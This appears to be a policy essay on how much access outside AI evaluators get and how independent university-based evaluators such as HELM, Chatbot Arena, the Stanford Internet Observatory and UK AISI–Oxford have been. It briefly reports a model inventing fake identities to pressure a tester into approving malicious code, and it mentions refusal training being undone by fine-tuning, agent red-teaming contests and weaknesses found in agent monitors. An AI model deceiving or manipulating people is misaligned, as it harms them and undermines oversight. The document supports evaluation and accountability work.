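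Developers have also become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any training code in 2020, but developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 released in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most expensive models. For 45 of the 95 models, developers offered access through an *API*, a connection that lets other people's software send questions to the developer's computers and receive answers. A researcher with only API access can see a model's answers but has to guess why it gave them.

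### What each kind of access can show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access.

| Kind of access | What a tester can do | A question she can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read the answers | Does the chatbot give worse medical advice to people who write poor English? |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as how likely the model was to choose each possible next word | How close did the model come to giving a harmful answer? |
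| White-box | Inspect the parameters and internal activity, and retrain the model | Has the model lost a dangerous ability, or only learned to refuse? |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, the code and the company's own test results | Did the company know about a fault before it released the model? |

Pre-release testing can use any of these kinds of access. Finding a fault is most useful at that stage, because the company can still fix it or cancel the release.

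Black-box testing can reveal faults in a model but can't prove that it has none. If a tester asks 10,000 randomly chosen questions and gets no dangerous answers, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day could still give about 30,000 dangerous answers in that time. This estimate holds only if her questions resemble the ones people really ask, and someone who wants to misuse the model will look for unusual ones.

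Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, ask the same questions, and compare the answers. A white-box tester can also check whether the model's internal activity reveals the user's politics. If it doesn't, she has much better evidence that the model isn't pandering. If it does, she has to keep looking, because the model may encode the user's politics without changing its answers.

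White-box access matters even more when testing for dangerous abilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have found that retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of this training. A black-box tester who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model could answer the request without its refusal training. This matters if the company plans to publish the model's parameters or lets customers retrain it, or if the model might be stolen.

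Company records can show where a fault came from. Outside researchers could examine widely used training datasets only because the data were available, and they found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier users had overlooked.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* may be biased because three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, and many of the others were academics who would also benefit from more access. But its technical argument is sound regardless of who makes it. The researchers also acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are imperfect, so white-box access doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

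*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a good case for black-box testing, which provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any type of model, is easy to repeat thousands of times, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, because a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well. Still, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, and Casper and colleagues want more than the minimum.

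Black-box access is enough for many of the questions that suit universities, such as whether a chatbot spreads misinformation, but not for checking a company's claim that its model has no hidden dangerous abilities.

### Obstacles to testing a public model

A professor who wants to know whether a chatbot would help a poisoner has to ask it the questions a poisoner would ask. Her account then looks like a criminal's, and the company may close it. If she has broken the terms of service, the company might also sue her. Even if companies rarely do this, a doctoral student could sensibly choose a different topic to avoid the risk.

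*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. A *legal safe harbour* would protect good-faith, public-interest research from lawsuits, provided the researchers followed established practice for reporting security flaws. A *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers doing the same work from having their accounts closed.

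They also argued that companies should not have "sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. This is probably the most important detail of the proposal, because a promise not to punish researchers matters mainly when their findings embarrass the company, which is also when the company's judgement of their motives is least reliable.

A safe harbour could leave a company's automatic checks in place to guard against criminals who claim to be researchers. If the checks suspended a researcher's account, the safe harbour could give her a quick way to get it back, and her university could confirm who she is.

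The established practice for reporting flaws comes from computer security, where a researcher usually tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. This works less well for AI. Casper and colleagues note that attacks developed on one model often work on others, so a professor who warns one company may leave its rivals' customers exposed, while warning every company spreads details of the attack. They also note that training a model on the examples where it failed can leave the underlying problem in place. A 90-day deadline may therefore pass without a real repair, and the professor would have to decide whether to publish anyway.

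Companies also change and withdraw models. If a researcher tests a chatbot in March and a journal's reviewers ask for more tests in September, the model may no longer be available. Researchers at another laboratory who get a different result can't tell whether the first researcher made a mistake or the company changed the model. If she saves every question and answer along with the model's version number, other people can check her analysis, but they still can't ask the old model new questions.

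Some programmes, such as the NAIRR pilot and Meta's recent grants, make company models cheaper for academics to use but mostly don't give them deeper access. OpenAI has run a Red-Teaming Network and a Preparedness Challenge, in which outsiders help the company look for dangers. According to Casper and colleagues, industry programmes like these were publicly known to have offered only black-box access and limited documents by early 2024. OpenAI did let customers retrain GPT-3.5, an older model, through an API without seeing its parameters. A company could offer researchers more such tools without handing over the model.

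### Why deeper access is awkward for a university

Researchers normally have to promise secrecy before they can test an unreleased model or read a company's records. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

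A university department would find this confidentiality hard to copy. Doctoral students present unfinished work at seminars, ask colleagues for help and have to publish a thesis. A student who spends two years on a model she can't name may have no work she can submit for examination.

Developers may also want to review a paper before publication. They may have the right to comment, to delete confidential details or to block publication. Some universities' open-research rules forbid giving a company the power to block publication. An American research group that lets a company delete some of the group's findings may also lose its exemption from export controls, and its foreign doctoral students might then need government licences to take part.

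Security is a further problem because models can be stolen and AI agents can cause damage outside the laboratory during a test. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during a UK AISI test and used them to pressure a real volunteer to approve malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. If this can happen to a specialist government body, a university group with four GPUs and a shared server needs to be very careful about which systems and people its agents can reach.

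Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to give outsiders deep access without letting them take anything away. Researchers could work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. They could sign confidentiality agreements like those that bind financial auditors. Or a company could give them a mock version of the model to write tests on, then run those tests on the real one.

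The mock version would suit universities best because researchers could write the tests in their own offices, without needing a secure facility. But the company would see every test before running it and could prepare the model for it. Researchers would also have to trust the company to run the tests properly.

### Who gets deeper access?

Companies have so far given the deepest access mostly to government institutes and a few specialist organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. None of these is a university, though Anthropic said it was in early talks with several other organisations it didn't name.

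Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, including in how such tests go wrong. It also wants them not to own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Many professors would meet these conditions, and a university would depend less on Anthropic than METR does. A computer science department that lost access could still teach students and study other models, whereas METR would lose a large part of its work.

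METR has become a fairly large presence inside the industry. It lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says these companies have given it free access to their models. It also works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An outsider with an ordinary account couldn't have done this, because the systems run only inside the company.

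Government institutes have some advantages over METR. They can employ staff with security clearance, and companies have good reasons to stay on good terms with governments. But ministers can redirect a public institute or decide that a finding is too sensitive to publish. A tenured professor is harder to silence than a civil servant, which is one reason to involve academics even if they get less access.

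### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is the best recent example of the benefits and drawbacks of deep access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors might improve its models faster than anyone can check that they are safe.

According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. The study took about 27 weeks of one person's time. A university could easily supply that much labour, so permission was harder to get than staff time.

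METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main published calculation uses Anthropic's combined score on many tests, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

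Access to private documents let METR correct an impression left by Anthropic's public report. In that report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and it called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was therefore true by that measure, but "about 2" would have been much more informative.

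METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could have argued this convincingly from public information.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material included estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving and details of what was slowing its research down. The public evidence supports a wide range of answers, and readers have to trust METR's judgment that the answer lies near the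 middle of that range.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. This protection is valuable because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Without it, they might have assumed that the published numbers were the main evidence.

Anthropic also influenced the study without deleting anything. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Brinsa reports that the company could also decline individual requests for information. A company can therefore limit what evaluators publish by controlling what they see.

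One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's contribution. Universities should expect similar conflicts of interest, because developers want to hire professors and students who are good enough to evaluate leading models.

METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. A single case offers some evidence against this worry. In May, METR (2026) had published a review saying that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and three months later Anthropic gave METR access for the larger study. But a company might react differently to a finding that delayed a profitable product.

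### How the terms changed

The terms of METR's access have varied widely within one year. In the spring, METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review.

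| METR's work | What METR saw | What companies could do | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, including the reasoning they write out before answering | Withhold private evidence | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so |
| Review of misalignment risks, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
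| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data, interviews and a private risk report | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but nothing was cut from it. The reviewers had read only one report, so Anthropic had fewer secrets to protect. The most material was cut from the November assessment, in which METR had much more to look at. A company's formal powers are therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn.

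Anthropic has announced better terms for METR's new, employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Sizov (2026) described these terms in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. In November, Anthropic used a much broader right to redact anything non-public. The study had started two months before the announcement, so it may have run on older terms. The next few reports will show whether the narrower categories leave readers with more evidence.

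### Are the developers' limits justified?

Developers have good reason to protect the parameters of a closed model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Every extra person with access adds some risk. Casper and colleagues reply that evaluators may be less of a threat to trade secrets than employees are, because companies constantly recruit one another's researchers. This is a good argument for giving access to a few carefully chosen academics, but a weaker one for giving it to every department that applies.

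Developers also worry that published tests will help people misuse a model. This is a reason to withhold the exact questions that produced dangerous instructions, but not a good reason to hide how often the model gave them. The public can learn about the danger from that rate without learning how to misuse the model.

Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic said its redactions in the November assessment were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". People who think companies are building AI too quickly may welcome this, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more.

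Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much evidence as possible. She points out that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so public reports are the main way they learn safety methods from each other. She also wants scientists outside the companies to help set safety standards, because they would suffer from a disaster like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster progress. These scientists currently know too little to take part effectively. Published evidence would help them do so, and would also let them judge the evaluators and notice if a company had picked a friendly one.

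She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. When METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, for example, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Six weeks after her article, METR's study of Anthropic fell well short of her standard, though METR had not asked for the study's redactions.

Cotra and Anthropic are partly worried about different information. Everyone is probably safer if rivals learn how Anthropic monitors its agents, but the AI race may speed up if they learn how it trains models faster. The November study was especially difficult because it was about the speed of research, so the evidence about risk and the trade secrets were largely the same facts.

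Most academic tests, such as studies of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice or treats some patients worse than others, reveal almost nothing about how to build a better model. Developers therefore have their weakest case for restricting the kind of testing that universities do most. Promising not to sue those researchers or close their accounts would not reveal any secrets.

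## How independent have university-based evaluators been in practice?

University-based evaluators have published many results that were unwelcome to the companies supporting them. Their two clearest failures of independence had causes other than company support. Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models that began at Berkeley, gave large developers advantages over smaller ones. The Stanford Internet Observatory stopped studying elections after political attacks and lawsuits.

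Most of the other worries are about conflicts of interest that have no documented effect on the findings. Treating a conflict as proof of distortion is unfair to honest researchers and makes real distortions harder to spot.

### Stanford's benchmarks and indexes

In 2022, researchers at the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), launched HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. Until then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests, so buyers and researchers had trouble comparing models. CRFM put 30 models from 12 developers through the same tests and scored them on fairness, toxicity and robustness as well as accuracy. By CRFM's count, the average model had previously been run on about 18% of HELM's core tests, and HELM raised that to 96%.

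An OpenAI model was the most accurate, and an Anthropic model did nearly as well as a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times its size. Anthropic and Microsoft had let the researchers test models that the public couldn't use, but Google's PaLM, one of the strongest models of the time, was missing because CRFM had no access to it. A company could therefore avoid a bad result by not giving the researchers access to its model.

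Company money also affected which tests HELM included. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists adding financial tests among the projects that its industry collaborations supported. These tests may well be useful to everyone, and nothing suggests that a company influenced the scores. But a charity that wanted HELM to test how models advise people in debt would have had to find its own funding.

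CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose. Researchers check 100 items, such as how much computing power a company used to train its main model, and award one point for each item the company adequately discloses.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

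Companies first responded by disclosing more. For the 2024 edition, CRFM asked them to submit reports on their own practices, and they each revealed new information on about 17 of the 100 questions on average. The improvement didn't last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Seven companies submitted reports that year, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers had to collect the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

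The average fell partly because the researchers rewrote the list for 2025 with harder questions. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both a year later.

Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a very good one. The index can therefore push a company to disclose a little more, but it has not made the largest developers transparent.

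Some of these companies also support the institute that hosts the index. Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* offers companies membership for $5 million a year for three years. Each year, $1.155 million of the fee goes to research and other activities that match the member's priorities. The brochure includes praise from executives at Google, IBM and Wells Fargo. Stanford HAI's *Industry* page lists cheaper memberships, from $75,000 to $1 million a year. Members who pay $1 million "help shape the problems" that researchers study and get an early look at results.

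Stanford HAI's income was $36.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *HAI Annual Report 2025*. About 84% was "gifts and other income", a category that does not separate companies from individual donors. One founding member paying the full price would supply about 14% of the total. Losing that member would noticeably reduce HAI's income, but HAI could continue to operate.

IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, could look like favoritism because IBM supports HAI. But the researchers explain the score with facts that anyone can check. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did. Google also supports HAI, yet it finished in a group of companies that averaged only 36, which suggests that the researchers were not favoring their institute's funders.

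Individual researchers have also had possible conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman, who co-led the 2025 index, started a job at Google that October. The team disclosed this, said it had already finished the scores, and had a colleague review his contributions. These steps were sensible, though a researcher who hopes to work for a company has a stake in it before starting there. Percy Liang, who directs CRFM, co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models. He might gain if open developers looked good, but three of the most influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged just 30 on the index.

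HAI also publishes the AI Index, the annual report that supplied many of the earlier figures on notable models and computing power. The *AI Index Report 2026* describes itself as independent. According to Business Data Solutions, its supporters include Google, OpenAI, Infosys, the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Five of the 18 people on its steering committee list a company among their affiliations, and four of those companies (Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and AI21 Labs) develop AI models. James Manyika, the committee member from Google, also contributed to the chapters on the economy and science.

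Even so, the AI Index is a good example of academics publishing something unwelcome to their funders. The first finding in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) chapter is that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and it names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. OpenAI and Google fund the report, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sits on its steering committee.

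This was a fairly mild test of independence, however, because the industry already knew how secretive these companies had become, and the finding probably lost them few customers. A funder might react very differently if the AI Index reported that the funder's chatbot gave worse medical advice than a rival's. Outsiders also can't see which subjects the committee considered and left out.

### Chatbot Arena

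Researchers and students at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor to the site asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into a score for each model. The gap between two scores predicts how often the higher-scoring model will win:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 38 points on Arena should win about 55% of the time, and one that leads by 100 points about 64%. Small gaps matter to developers because the best models are so close together. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) used Arena scores to compare the leading companies in March 2026 and found only 22 points between Anthropic in first place and OpenAI in fourth. Any bias in Arena's scores would also affect the AI Index's comparison.

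The project became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and is now called Arena. It raised $100 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by UC Investments, which manages the University of California's portfolio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025). Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) reports that UC Investments also co-led the next round, which raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.7 billion.

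Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). The Next Web (2026) reported that its paid evaluation service was bringing in $30 million a year by December 2025 and more than three times that by June 2026. The University of California, where the project began, also profits if Arena does well.

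The best evidence of distortion, though, comes from before these investments. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data on two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena had let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions on the main ranking in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories.

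Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly equivalent to a margin of plus or minus 20. On average, the best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high, while a company that enters one model gets no such boost.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a small model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The gap is well within the margin of error, so chance alone can move a model several places. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Their simulations are less convincing, because in one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50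 points from testing 20.

Developers of closed models also received much more of Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. Some of the difference came from how often the site showed each company's models. A Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, while models from Reka, a small company, peaked at 3.3%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it had officially retired only 47.

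Arena data is valuable because developers can train on it. Singh and colleagues trained one version of a model without Arena data and another with Arena data as 70% of its training mix. On a test made from Arena questions, the first version won 23.5% of its contests and the second won 49.9%. The second version did little better than the first on other tasks. A company with a lot of Arena data can therefore climb the ranking without making its model much more useful elsewhere.

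Eight of the 13 people who wrote the study worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, which is a good reason to check its claims carefully. They disclosed this, and they say the project began when they noticed that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. Arena has confirmed the most important claim, that developers could test several versions of a model before release.

Arena disputed other parts of the study, saying it published a score only for the model a company released and rejecting the claim that entering several versions automatically brings an advantage, The Decoder reported. It also pointed out that its code and millions of its votes are public. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by the first reply, arguing that it did not address the main objection, that a company can test dozens of versions and release whichever one scores highest.

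In a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state openly that every developer may test several versions and to mark retired models clearly. If a company tests more than 10 versions at once, LMArena will label the winner's score "provisional" until that version has 2,000 new votes. LMArena argues that the bias fades quickly as new votes come in.

They are at least partly right about luck. New votes don't favour the lucky version, so its score should drift back down. If the old votes still count, however, 2,000 new ones only halve an advantage built up over the first 2,000. New votes also can't correct for a version that a company picked because it flatters Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would limit a company to perhaps three versions at a time and prevent it from withdrawing a score.

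Arena has also publicly criticised a large developer. In April 2025, it said Meta should have made clear that its high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters (Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests so people could judge for themselves, and it added the publicly downloadable version.

Of these cases, Chatbot Arena has the strongest evidence that an evaluator's practices affected its results. Nobody has shown that a company paid for a better score. Singh and colleagues think the problems may have built up gradually, as the organisers made repeated concessions to large developers. Arena was still largely an academic project at the time, so its university origins did not prevent the problems. Its later investments and customers add a financial reason to keep large developers happy, but there is no public evidence yet that this has changed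 the ranking.

### Zico Kolter's roles

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how people can attack AI models and how developers can defend them. In 2023 his team found an automated way to get past the safeguards of leading chatbots, and in 2024 he joined OpenAI's board.

Kolter still chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, described him as the committee's chair when it appointed the researcher Paul Christiano as a member in September 2026. Datadog's 2025 conference biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists him as head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, chief expert at the engineering company Bosch, and co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, which tests AI systems and sells security for them.

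He has not hidden these roles. OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University both mentioned Bosch and Gray Swan when he joined the board in August 2024. They described him as an adviser to Gray Swan, and the later biography adds that he co-founded it. The difference matters a little because founders usually own shares, while advisers may not.

At OpenAI, Kolter is an overseer rather than an outside evaluator. Fortune (2025) reported that his four-person committee can block the release of models it considers unsafe. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had delayed releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. The coalition, which has no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, calls this limited evidence that the nonprofit is doing its job.

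Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest when it tests models, because a co-founder sits on OpenAI's board. If it rates an OpenAI model highly or criticises a rival's, readers may wonder whether the board seat influenced the result. A doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who finds a serious fault in ChatGPT may also be reluctant to embarrass a company whose safety committee is led by the head of her department, even if he would welcome the paper.

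There is no public evidence that any of this has changed a finding. In 2025 Gray Swan ran a contest with UK AISI in which people made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts worked, and every agent failed at least some of the time. The firm was clearly willing to publish unfavorable results, but because every agent failed, no single company had much reason to complain.

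A published rule on when Kolter recuses himself would help. Christiano also works for the US government's AI testing centre, and the Foundation's announcement says he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI. The announcement gives no similar rule for Kolter's work at Gray Swan or Carnegie Mellon. He may follow one privately, but readers of a Gray Swan report can't take it into account.

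### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory lost much of its staff because of political and legal pressure, with no AI company involved. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded it in 2019 to study the abuse of online platforms. Foundations paid for most of its early work. In 2020 it joined the University of Washington and other partners to track false claims about voting. The partners published their findings and reported some posts to social media companies, which removed or labelled a portion of them. A similar project in 2021 tracked false claims about vaccines.

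Republican politicians accused researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory of helping the government censor conservatives. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee demanded the Observatory's documents, and activists sued Stanford and some of its staff. Defending the researchers reportedly cost the university millions of dollars. Students who worked on the projects also faced online harassment.

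Stamos left his post as director in late 2023. By June 2024 Stanford had not renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, the research manager, and press reports said most of the remaining staff would have to find other jobs. The Observatory said it would not study the 2024 election or any later one.

Stanford denied that it was closing the Observatory because of outside pressure, saying that the founding grants were running out and that work on child safety would continue. Both pressure and expiring grants could have contributed, since an expensive lawsuit makes a research group much harder to fund. Later that month, the Supreme Court dismissed the best-known case about the alleged censorship, which was against the federal government, because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials had caused their injuries.

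Its critics fairly questioned the researchers' role. Publishing a study of false claims is ordinary research, but a professor who also reports individual posts to a platform takes part in decisions about what other people can say. Congress may reasonably ask how that works. This doesn't mean the findings were wrong, and neither the politicians nor the lawsuits showed that a funder had changed them.

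The damage was in lost research. The Observatory had shown that it could also evaluate AI. In December 2023, its researcher David Thiel reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The organisation behind the dataset took it offline. A group with fewer staff and large legal bills will find fewer problems like this, and a professor elsewhere who saw what happened to the Observatory may choose a less controversial subject.

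The Observatory did well on most tests of independence. It had several funders, published freely, and could study a good deal of public material without asking anyone's permission. But politicians and activists could still punish it, and Stanford's wealth did not remove that danger.

### Safety institutes at universities in Singapore and India

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) chapter notes that AI safety institutes have spread to more countries. Most of the best-known ones are government offices, but Singapore and India built theirs around universities.

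In 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute. The government had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million of public money. The centre already employed people who worked on privacy and AI testing, so Singapore didn't have to recruit a whole institute. Researchers there can also publish in journals and supervise students, which is harder in a government office.

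Much of the money comes through the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industry. The agency would probably welcome a better way to test chatbots, but it might be less pleased by a report that a chatbot was dangerous if it had just persuaded the company selling it to invest in Singapore.

In 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint exercise in which safety institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Both models were open-weight, so the testers didn't need permission. The result is useful to the public and also serves Singapore's interests, because people there speak several of the languages that American companies test least. But it was safe to publish, because a weakness that most models share doesn't single out any company.

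India announced its institute in January 2025 with a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central office works with groups at many universities. The electronics and IT ministry runs the wider programme and had already chosen projects at several universities. One project, at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, is on making models forget part of what they have learned. Another, at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi, is on tools for assessing the fairness of AI models.

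Spreading evaluation work across universities makes it harder to silence. If the Indian ministry that funds the work cut off a critic in Jodhpur, researchers in Delhi could still repeat her tests. But the ministry funds all of them and also promotes India's AI industry, so a threat to one group could easily worry the rest. Small groups are also less able than one large institute to negotiate with OpenAI or Google for access to an unreleased model.

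No public record shows a minister or company changing either institute's findings. This is weak evidence of independence, because both institutes are young and have mostly worked on methods, tools and joint exercises. A better test would come if one of them found a serious fault in a system its own government had bought.

### Persuasion research by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford

UK AISI and the University of Oxford have worked together to study how well AI can change people's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

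Comparing the AI with experts makes the result much more informative, because an AI that beats an ordinary person in an argument may only be beating someone who is tired or badly prepared. Professional canvassers persuade people for a living, and donating costs people money, unlike answering a survey.

The partnership grew out of earlier research. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about political issues. They found that training a model to persuade had a larger effect than tailoring its arguments to each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a developer that rewards its chatbot for persuading people may also be teaching it to mislead them.

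Each partner supplied something the other would have struggled to provide. A government institute can pay for tens of thousands of participants and has engineers who can retrain large models. Oxford has social scientists who can measure changes of opinion, and its name gives readers some assurance that the study is not simply a government report. The researchers also needed no special access for the 2025 study. They could query closed models through ordinary connections and retrain open-weight ones themselves, so no developer could block the results by closing one account.

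The two partners shared some staff. Kobi Hackenburg worked at the institute while he was at Oxford, and Christopher Summerfield, a senior researcher on the 2025 study, was both an Oxford professor and a research director at the institute. This probably made the work faster and better, but if ministers had wanted to suppress the results, some of the people best placed to object would have been paid by the government. Both partners also have ties to OpenAI, which collaborates with Oxford and has given money to the institute's fund for alignment research.

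There is no evidence that any of these ties changed what the researchers found, and their results are not favourable to the companies or to a government that wants people to adopt AI quickly. The arrangement would face a harder test if the team studied a chatbot that the British government used to communicate with citizens. Ministers have shown with the Alan Turing Institute that they will redirect research they pay for, and the AI Security Institute has less legal independence than the Turing, which is a charity.

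### How the cases compare

The table shows how each case fares on the five tests of independence. An evaluator whose findings show no documented effect of pressure may never have faced any. The lack of a documented effect is therefore stronger evidence of independence for the AI Index, which has criticised its own funders, than for the institutes in Singapore and India.

| Case | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who controls publication? | What do the evaluators stand to gain? | Who can punish them? | Documented effect on findings |
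|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
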